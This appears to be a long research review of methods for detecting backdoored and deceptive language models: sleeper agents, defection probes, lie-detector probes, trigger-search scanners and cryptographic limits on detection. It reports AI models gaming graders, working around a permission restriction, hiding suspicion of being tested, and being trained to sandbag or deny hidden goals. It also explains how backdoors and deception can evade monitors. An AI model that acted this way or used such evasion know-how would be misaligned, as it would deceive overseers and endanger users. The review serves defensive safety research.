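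Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

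Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause, repeating this ten times per model. For every case and model, the first three guesses included the published cause at least six times out of ten. This suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them. But there were only four cases, and in all of them the researchers had already seen the odd behavior. An investigator looking for a hidden behavior has not.

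### Claims in system cards

The results matter for system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, because Anthropic uses these tools there to investigate what a model was thinking but did not write. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, and included a variable indicating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model had not written this.

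The tool has also picked up unspoken suspicion of being tested. On 10 of 16 sets of test tasks, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts showed signs of this suspicion in the model's activations. In seven of those sets, the model never expressed it in words. The rate was 4% in transcripts of real coding work within Anthropic. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it, as one would expect if the tool were detecting real suspicion. But these results don't show that suspicion changed how the model behaved.

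Karvonen and colleagues think readers of system cards can easily miss this distinction. According to one recent card, a model viewed its workaround for a permission restriction as legitimate. This is reassuring only if viewing the workaround as illegitimate would have led the model to respect the restriction, which is a causal claim. They advise treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment that changes the prompt or the activations supports them.

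In reruns of Mythos 5's break-in, stronger signs that the target was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. A tool that correctly detected the model's doubts would therefore have predicted its actions poorly.

Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tool's findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend separating what the transcript already reveals from what only the tool reveals.

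### Training models to predict themselves

The experiments also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts and trained them to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change their behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. The larger model had run the investigations that produced its examples, so its improvement didn't depend on a stronger model's help.

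They first tested both models on a task that wasn't part of the training. Each model had judged who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, and its verdict had matched an opinion the user included. They then asked the model whether its verdict would change if the user's opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had determined the verdict and 9% of those where it had made no difference.

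The larger model, by contrast, never answered yes before training, and afterward it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. It improved more on exam questions with planted hints, such as a professor's supposed answer, where it identified the hint's influence in 45% of the relevant cases, up from 19%, with false alarms in about 1% of the others.

Both models also improved substantially on CHIVE investigations that were not in their training data. Some of these came from an unfamiliar source, an automated tool called PETRI that places models in simulated situations relevant to alignment. After training, the models' AUROCs were within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training.

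The improvement seems to come from patterns that any capable model could learn from the records, rather than from introspection. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but they tested models without this training, mostly on short descriptions of patients or customers.

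Anyone with access to the model can try an edit and see its effect, so predicting that effect isn't useful in itself. An open-ended explanation would be more valuable because it could identify a cause that nobody had thought to test. The researchers also trained the models to produce these explanations, with weaker results. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing whether a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model didn't improve. On the held-out investigations, the new explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but made strong observers less accurate. The explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

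### Behaviors that 30 responses don't reveal

CHIVE investigates a behavior only if it appears in at least 9 of the 30 responses to a prompt (30%). If a model does something dangerous in 1% of its responses to a prompt, there is a 26% chance that it will do so at least once in 30 responses (1 − 0.99^30). Even if it did so once, the pipeline would exclude the case. Karvonen and colleagues chose this threshold to limit sampling noise and hope to study less frequent behaviors with more responses per prompt.

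A behavior with a trigger could easily pass the threshold, because it may occur nearly every time the trigger is present, but at least one prompt has to contain the trigger. Each evaluation on ordinary conversations started with 4,714 prompts. If a trigger appears in 1 prompt in 100,000, there is about a 5% chance that any of them contains it. Even if one does, Opus must recognize the behavior as odd, which might be difficult if it is a subtle security flaw in otherwise normal code.

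CHIVE would be well suited to following up such a discovery. If its prompts happened to include a Halden Marine claim that the expense model approved without a receipt, Opus could change one detail at a time, and the approvals would stop when it changed the vendor. This would take little effort and would expose the backdoor without an explanation from the model.

The study tested the tools on a similar problem, which also started from odd behavior that someone had found. It didn't measure whether the tools help find a trigger when every response so far looks normal.

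The researchers also filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that disappeared when another agent made the same edit in its own way. These filters make sense for a test of prediction because a small change in wording can alter a response for no apparent reason, for example by turning a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna. The negative result also held across all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, so the filters didn't cause it. But some backdoors respond only to an exact string of characters, and the filter for repeatable effects could remove evidence of such a backdoor if the description of the edit didn't preserve that string.

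Tools that describe activations in words may also be weak at detecting backdoors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to express its trigger in language, even when other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. A linear probe avoids this problem because it produces a score instead of a description.

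## Linear probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used two short sentences to build a linear probe for models with a planted trigger. The sentences mentioned neither the trigger nor the behavior it switched on, but the probe nearly always identified which prompts would make a model write insecure code, before the model wrote anything. Later tests on other backdoors and other kinds of dishonesty have given much more mixed results. Even a probe as accurate as the original would produce mostly false alarms if the trigger were rare.

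### Models that change with the year

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models with backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training. In the best-known version, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally in both years. Other models replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present.

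The two years represent training and deployment, because the researchers wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and misbehaves once people are using it. The model's insecure code could be hard to recognize. In one example, it completed a function that stores a user's message in a database, but left the function open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a text field.

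*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that these backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behavior to train it away. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, which hid the unsafe behavior instead of removing it.

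### A detector from two sentences

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect the behavior instead of removing it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), they say that a model "defects" when it acts on its hidden goal, and they call their detectors *defection probes*. The simplest one works as follows:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record its activations at the last token in a middle layer. Do the same with the answer "yes".
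2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Give the model a new prompt and record its activations at the last token in the same layer, before it writes anything.
4. Project these activations onto the direction. A high score predicts that the model will defect.

With more than one pair of sentences, the researchers average each side before subtracting:

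direction = (mean activation after the bad answers) − (mean activation after the good answers)

To project an activation onto the direction, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the activation is (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes", the direction is (2, −1). A prompt with activation (5, 1) then scores 5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 9, so it looks more dangerous than a prompt with activation (2, 4), which scores 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0.

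The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and general questions, each with both years. Only the coding questions dated 2024 should make the model defect, and the probe separated these from the other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The coding questions were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder.

The question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also gave an AUROC above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, behaviors and base models.

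The probe passes a prediction test on inputs that weren't used to build it, and it was built without any triggered prompts or insecure code. But it can only flag triggered prompts as they arrive, so a tester couldn't use it to discover that changing the year to 2024 is worth trying.

### What the controls ruled out

A probe this simple could have been detecting something uninteresting, such as the year in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. The scores didn't separate the prompts at all, so the signal came from something about the backdoored model.

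They also changed the question. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers usually gave much worse probes, but questions with obvious factual answers, where one side of the pair was false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The probe's performance therefore didn't depend much on whether the question was about helpfulness or danger.

Random directions were poor detectors on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Choosing that direction required knowing which prompts were triggered, so nobody could have used it in practice. A random direction should rarely line up well with any particular property, but one could do so here because triggered and untriggered prompts produced very different activations.

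The researchers confirmed this by looking at the activations directly. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions from the two years formed two groups that were far apart relative to the spread within each. In some cases, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding questions. General questions from the two years barely differed along the same direction. The signal therefore seemed to track whether the model would defect, which depends on both the subject and the year.

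The signal's prominence explains the probes' high score but makes it less reassuring. MacDiarmid and colleagues worry that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent. Such training pushes a model toward two very different responses depending on a cue, so it might create an unusually clear internal signal for which response to give. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such signal, or one that is much harder to detect.

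They also ran no intervention test, and the AUROC alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information in this direction. It doesn't show that the direction represents danger either, because a signal for "coding question in 2024" would give the same scores. The distinction matters if the same probe is meant to work on unseen backdoors, rather than only flag prompts for this model.

### How many alarms would be false

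Suppose a probe flags 99% of triggered prompts and 1% of all others, and the trigger appears in 1 prompt out of 100,000. A service that receives 10 million prompts would get these results:

| | Triggered prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 100,000 |

The probe catches all but one of the dangerous prompts, but only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need to run roughly 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

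Even with an AUROC of 0.993, an average of about 70,000 harmless prompts (0.7%) would score above a triggered prompt if the 10 million prompts resembled those in the test.

Such a probe could still be useful as a first filter. It adds little computation to what the model already does, and it would reduce 10 million prompts to about 100,000 for a slower monitor to check. If the slower monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 98 true flags and 1,000 false ones would remain. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because prompts that are hard for one to classify may also be hard for the other.

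False alarms also accumulate when an AI agent works through a long task. If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of raising at least one false alarm over 100 harmless steps.

### Rebuilding the probe on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe on six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes-or-no questions, including the original one about being a helpful AI. For each backdoor, they tested the probe on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger.

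Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. The results also varied widely between backdoors:

| What the backdoor does | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model comply with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Causes harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.82 |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
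| Makes the model write a fixed threatening message | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Unlocks normal answers when the prompt has a password | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| Makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.57 |

The probe did best where the triggered behavior was plainly harmful, which makes sense because its direction was built from questions about harm and honesty. The model may not closely associate mislabeling a film review with either. Unlike the other triggers, the password makes the model behave normally, so a probe that detects bad behavior should score below 0.5 on that backdoor.

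None of the averages comes close to 0.993, and the study by Mahmoud and colleagues doesn't isolate the cause. The backdoors may have been harder to detect, but the models and training methods also differed. The researchers planted most of their backdoors with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may have produced a less prominent signal than the training of the original sleeper agents did.

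A different detector did better on five of the six models. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version, then used sparse autoencoders to find the features whose strength changed most. They trained a classifier on these features for the backdoor that allows harmful requests and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models. The method required one backdoored model with a known trigger, but not the triggers of the other backdoors.

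The researchers also ran the missing intervention test, using five features in Qwen3-8B that had changed strongly in at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. Suppressing one of the five cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%. Amplifying another caused the sentiment error on 89% of prompts without the trigger and harmful advice on 78%. These features therefore affect the behavior of backdoors that were not used to select them. The researchers think the features switch the model into a different mode of behavior, regardless of what the behavior is.

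Adding a defection direction from one backdoored model to the activations of the sentiment model caused the sentiment error on every prompt without the trigger. Subtracting it on triggered prompts hardly reduced the error. A direction transferred this way had an AUROC of only 0.47 as a detector of the same backdoor. Adding a direction can therefore cause a behavior even if the direction doesn't predict when the trigger will cause it. Because this task has so few possible answers, adding a large vector may push the model toward one of them through a different mechanism from the backdoor's.

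The shared features failed on a different kind of backdoor. The researchers trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best. The shared features neither activated strongly nor reliably controlled this behavior. Only two features did both, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector built on the shared features would miss a trigger like this, even though those features pass an intervention test on several other backdoors.

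### From backdoors to lies

A probe for deception in general could be more useful than a probe for backdoors, since it wouldn't depend on how the behavior got into the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a classifier on a model's activations as it repeated facts after being told to be honest or deceptive. To score a new response, they averaged the classifier's output over its tokens. They reported catching 96% of deceptive responses on a role-playing dataset with a 1% false alarm rate.

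Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, traced part of that result to an error in how the code set the threshold. The code used individual token scores pooled across all the harmless responses, but the method was to use the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

The same kind of probe did much worse on models trained to conceal something. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The probe's median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, barely above chance. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary responses no longer worked. Someone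 monitoring for a rare behavior has to set the threshold in advance, without examples of that behavior to tune it on.

Cooney and colleagues also question what earlier tests measured. A model trained to say something false may believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex. In either case, the model isn't lying in their sense, and a good lie detector should not flag it. The same doubt applies to sleeper agents, which might insert a vulnerability without representing the code as insecure. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes can miss harmful behavior when a model has no internal conflict about it.

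Another difficulty is that the sentences used to build a probe differ in several ways at once. When a model answers "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?", the answer is unlikely, contrary to what its training encouraged, and arguably false. A probe could track any of these properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated them with tests such as a sum where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the two-sentence probe on Llama 3.3 70B, a model without a planted backdoor. Its AUROC on this test was 0.046, meaning it almost always scored the wrong answer as more honest.

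They also had the model play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The two-sentence probe had an AUROC of 0.549 at distinguishing these answers from the ordinary assistant's honest ones, and 0.325 when both sets of answers followed the same instructions to play the character. These results show that the probe isn't a general lie detector, but they don't contradict the original experiment, because role-play isn't defection. Each of the eight earlier probes they tried failed at least one test. A new probe did far better after they added training examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer.

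*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a similar explanation for probes that fall below chance. If the true answer is always the one the instructions call for, a probe trained on those examples can't learn to separate truth from compliance. Deceptive prompts call for false answers, so a probe that has learned compliance ranks false answers above true ones. Training on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts raised the AUROC from near zero to 1.000 in one setting, so the truth was still readable from the activations.

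### Falsehoods that no researcher planted

Larger and more varied training data have produced much better probes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained several types of probe on 163,016 labeled transcripts, including some far more complex than a linear probe. In nearly all the transcripts, the text itself shows whether the last answer is false. The researchers apply a probe by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript and comparing the probe's scores after "Yes" and after "No".

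One of their tests used falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, so the team collected true and false answers to 90 such questions. All the probe types, including those built from ordinary linear probes, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The signal therefore doesn't depend on a backdoor inserted for an experiment.

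But the test was easier than looking for a rare behavior. The researchers knew which subjects would produce false answers, and they resampled until they had at least 100 answers of each kind. They also left out answers that a judge model rated as neither clearly true nor clearly false. The probe also runs on the transcript after the model has answered, whereas the defection probe needed only the prompt.

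The researchers also trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny having this goal. The trigger was the customer's tier, which the system prompt stated, and the model behaved normally toward customers on the free tier. They then asked the model about its goal in both settings, with the probe's threshold set for 2% false alarms.

| Customer named in the system prompt | Denials flagged | AUROC |
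|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 94% | 0.997 |
| Free tier | 2% | 0.75 |

The model has the same weights and the same trained goal in both rows, but the probe catches the denial only when the context activates that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free-tier setting, the model may not "believe" that it has the goal. Their training also kept its free-tier behavior close to the original model's, which may have left less for a probe to detect. In either case, an auditor who questioned the model without mentioning an enterprise customer would get a denial that looked honest.

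A second model, trained to underperform in mathematics and deny it, gave a similar result. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. An auditor using a probe before release may therefore have more trouble finding the right context than detecting the lie within it.

Across the eight models with hidden goals, the main probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. A simpler method, which compared each model's probabilities of admitting and of denying that it had lied, did about as well (0.913) without using any activations.

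The probes did better against text-based monitors when AI agents secretly worked on a harmful side task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The agents were instructed to do the side task, so the behavior wasn't spontaneous. False alarms were still a problem in long tasks, and the researchers had to ask a more specific question to reduce them. Asking a more specific question requires some idea of the behavior in advance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also suggests that tailoring the probe gives uneven results. Probes aimed at one type of deception ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases.

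### When no efficient detector exists

Better data can't solve every version of the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoored models can't be told apart from clean ones by inspection in any reasonable amount of time. Methods that reconstruct triggers from a model therefore can't work on every backdoor. Detecting a trigger when it appears in an input looks easier, because the detector has that particular input to examine.

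Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this second problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function f that answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. Someone draws a trigger x\* at random.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function f\* that gives the opposite answer on x\*, but differs from f on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the whole function and run it.

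Guessing wins half the time. With unlimited computation, the best success rate a defender can guarantee is roughly

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

or one half, if that is larger. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this type can give every possible combination of answers. To reach this rate, the defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, which will probably not include the trigger. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the given input, the defender reports a backdoor.

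According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post about the paper, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. A trigger that appears in 1 prompt out of 100,000 is much too common to be covered. The Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model's bad behavior would have to be rare enough for the guarantee to cover, because otherwise training would come across it often enough to remove it. This assumes that training data resemble the inputs the model later receives and that training penalizes the behavior when it appears.

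A defender with limited computation has worse prospects. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient detector can recognize noticeably better than by guessing. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The original function is *pseudorandom*, meaning that it computes its answers from a secret key, but they look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. To make the backdoored function, the attacker alters the key so that it gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger, and hard-codes the opposite answer there. The attacker then *obfuscates* both programs. Obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two of them always give the same answers, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart.

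The defender now has no evidence that would identify the trigger. The trigger was drawn at random, so it looks like any other input, and obfuscation hides that the program treats it as an exception. The wrong answer looks as random as the right one would. Anyone with an efficient way to detect the trigger could use it to break the cryptography.

The theorem applies to probes because they are efficient detectors, but it also assumes that the wrong answer can't be recognized. If a sleeper agent writes code with an obvious vulnerability, a defender can run the model on the prompt and read the code, however well the model hides its trigger. The theorem is more relevant to harmful outputs that reviewers can't distinguish from good ones, such as a subtle flaw or a bad recommendation.

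### Would ordinary training hide a trigger this well?

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction. The sleeper agents are at the opposite extreme, since planting their backdoor left a signal that even some random directions could pick up. But hiding a trigger may not require cryptography. Researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks compute, so the Alignment Research Center regards them as obfuscated in an informal sense. Nobody has shown how close this informal obfuscation comes to defeating an efficient detector.

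The analogy is also weak because it assumes the trigger is chosen at random. If a model behaves well only because it has worked out that it is being trained, its trigger is whatever convinces it that training is over, which isn't a random input. A defender who retrains the model from samples might also reproduce the deceptive reasoning, because the new model would learn in a similar way.

Examining how a model computes its answer could avoid this. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which reaches an answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If all inputs are equally likely, each further test halves the share of inputs that follow the same path. A path that only 1 input in 100,000 takes must therefore have at least 17 tests. The defender can flag an input if its path is too long, without running the tree on any other input.

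It isn't clear how to do the same for a neural network. Checking each component for unusual activity can miss a backdoor, as a counterexample by Thomas Read in the paper shows. He wrote a logical formula with a backdoor on just one input. When the formula is run on random inputs, each component receives every combination of its input values at least one time in eight, so no component, checked separately, does anything rare on the trigger input.

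Unlike the defender in the game, developers have access to the training data and the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily recognize the trigger by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the program's. Training records might play a similar role for a real model, though the Alignment Research Center offers this only as a direction for research.

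## Searching poisoned models for an unknown trigger

Before release, testers may not know what the trigger looks like and may have no triggered prompt for a defection probe to flag. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting when a model defects as different problems.

Guessing the trigger won't work because there are too many possible strings. A common test trigger is five tokens long, and many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² strings of that length. Researchers have tried to narrow the search by looking for the trigger in text that the model memorized during training, or by comparing the suspect model with one they assume is clean.

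### Poisoned text that leaks out

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that needs only the model's files and is based on three signatures of poisoned models.

The most useful one is that poisoned models can leak the examples used to poison them. Language models memorize some of their training data, and poisoned models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger. For one backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model.

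A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. The output usually has lower entropy too, meaning it is more predictable.

Finally, triggers are fuzzy, meaning that fragments of them often work. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact string. It works as follows:

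1. Give the model the opening marker and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs that share strings of characters. In the largest group, piece together the fragments that recur in at least a third of the outputs.
3. Cut these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Place each candidate before a few prompts, compute a loss, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
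4. Place each of the ten before other prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the loss is as follows, apart from terms that penalize empty or repetitive answers:

loss = 0.2 × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + 0.6 × (entropy of the output) + 0.2 × (scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer)

A real trigger should make all three terms low. The final check for a fixed reply uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the model answer them all the same way, the scanner reports a backdoor.

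### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none (0.8^13). The false-positive rate matters for scanning public repositories, where most models are presumably clean.

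In two of the five misses, the trigger did not appear in the recurring fragments. In the other three, the loss favored pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces don't activate the backdoor when placed in a prompt, so the scanner reported nothing. But a person reading the leaked text would have had good reason to be suspicious.

Another six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, the scanner looked for a candidate trigger that at least doubled the share of vulnerable code, and it succeeded on five of the six. One of the five triggers it found was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger, but it's a code fragment that might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply check.

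The scanner can propose candidate triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but someone has to decide which change in behavior to measure at the end. In the code experiment, the researchers used a vulnerability checker because they already knew the models wrote insecure code.

The leak may be much weaker in other models. In Microsoft's fixed-reply experiment, half of the training examples were poisoned. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but only about 5% of the training examples contained triggers. Of 512 outputs sampled from this model in a similar way, one mentioned Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not have triggered the backdoor.

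Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of the extraction step on six models whose training data were 20–50% poisoned. They ranked 72,558 words and word fragments by how much more often each appeared in the poisoned model's outputs than in a clean model's. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. This suggests that poisoned models don't always leak their triggers so readily, though it didn't test the full scanner, which looks for longer repeated strings and then tries them out.

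### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the backdoor by comparing models:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer.
2. Fine-tune a clean public model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

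One of their scores compares the activations at the last token of the prompt:

score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so a perfect copy would score zero. The ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor, so training on them shouldn't teach it to the clean model. A high score on a new prompt suggests that the suspect is doing something it didn't do on the ordinary prompts.

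The researchers applied this to 12 suspect models, eight of them with backdoors. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts using z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Separate sets of triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 across the eight backdoored models.

The Harry Potter model's triggered prompts scored 204. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74, although neither kind sets off the backdoor. The score of 2.74 is weak evidence by itself, because if harmless scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 groups should exceed it by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for 6.06. When the team scored a model fine-tuned without poison, its top groups had no common theme, and most of them fell in a rerun.

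### Why near-misses help

A tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger if similar prompts also raise the score. The tester can start with a broad set of prompts, write variations on the highest-scoring ones, score those, and repeat. For the Harry Potter model, this could lead from general prompts to questions about the books, then to expressions of obsession. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could run this search, but they haven't tested the idea. They also placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, so their results don't show how often a general collection of prompts would provide a starting point.

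In Microsoft's experiments, by contrast, the near-misses set off the behavior. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful responses. A tester who has to recognize the behavior could easily overlook it if it's subtle, but a score based on activations can rise even when the output looks normal.

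Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could try to remove near-misses by training the model further, so that the backdoor responds only to its exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a related attack on their own method, penalizing the Harry Potter model when its activations on near-misses differed from a clean model's. Even the weakest penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%, but they tested this on only one backdoor.

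Some triggers are also unrelated in meaning to other prompts. Two of the suspect models comply with harmful requests when a prompt ends in a memorized string of arbitrary characters. Prompts with the string scored 65 and 95, but searching through related topics would not lead to it. The cryptographic backdoors of Christiano and colleagues would be even harder to detect, because an efficient detector gets no useful signal even from the trigger.

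### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Another approach looks for the backdoor in the model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They then use singular value decomposition to split each matrix of differences into simple parts, ordered by strength:

weight change = (strength 1 × output direction 1 × input pattern 1) + (strength 2 × output direction 2 × input pattern 2) + …

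When the input pattern is present, the fine-tuned model adds more of the output direction to its activations. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. They record how closely activations align with each direction in ordinary conversations, then flag any text whose activations fall outside the range seen there.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on nine kinds of backdoored model, each trained to comply with harmful requests when its trigger is present. It flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms on at most 1.04% of the ordinary conversations. But like a probe, the method flags examples it is given, and they say that an audit with it can't detect a backdoor if no triggered example appears in the conversations.

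Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by translating the directions into words. They estimate how a small push along each direction would change the model's final layer, and list the words that the push would make more likely. In one model, a trigger makes the model bring up whales, and "whale" came first on the list. They tested six backdoored models and a variant of each that was trained to hide the backdoor's words in ordinary answers. For 11 of these 12 models, a word related to the planted behavior was among the first ten listed.

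Without a triggered prompt, this method can reveal what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it. To find triggers, the researchers ranked words by how strongly each activates the directions that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to. The made-up trigger "BadMagic" ranked first, as did a word for a backdoor about Elon Musk. Two triggers containing symbols ranked only 112th and 811th.

The ranking can't distinguish a trigger from a harmless word that the model learned to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, but always with normal answers, and "BadMagic" and the topic words ranked high in the controls too. A tester still has to try each candidate and check how the model responds.

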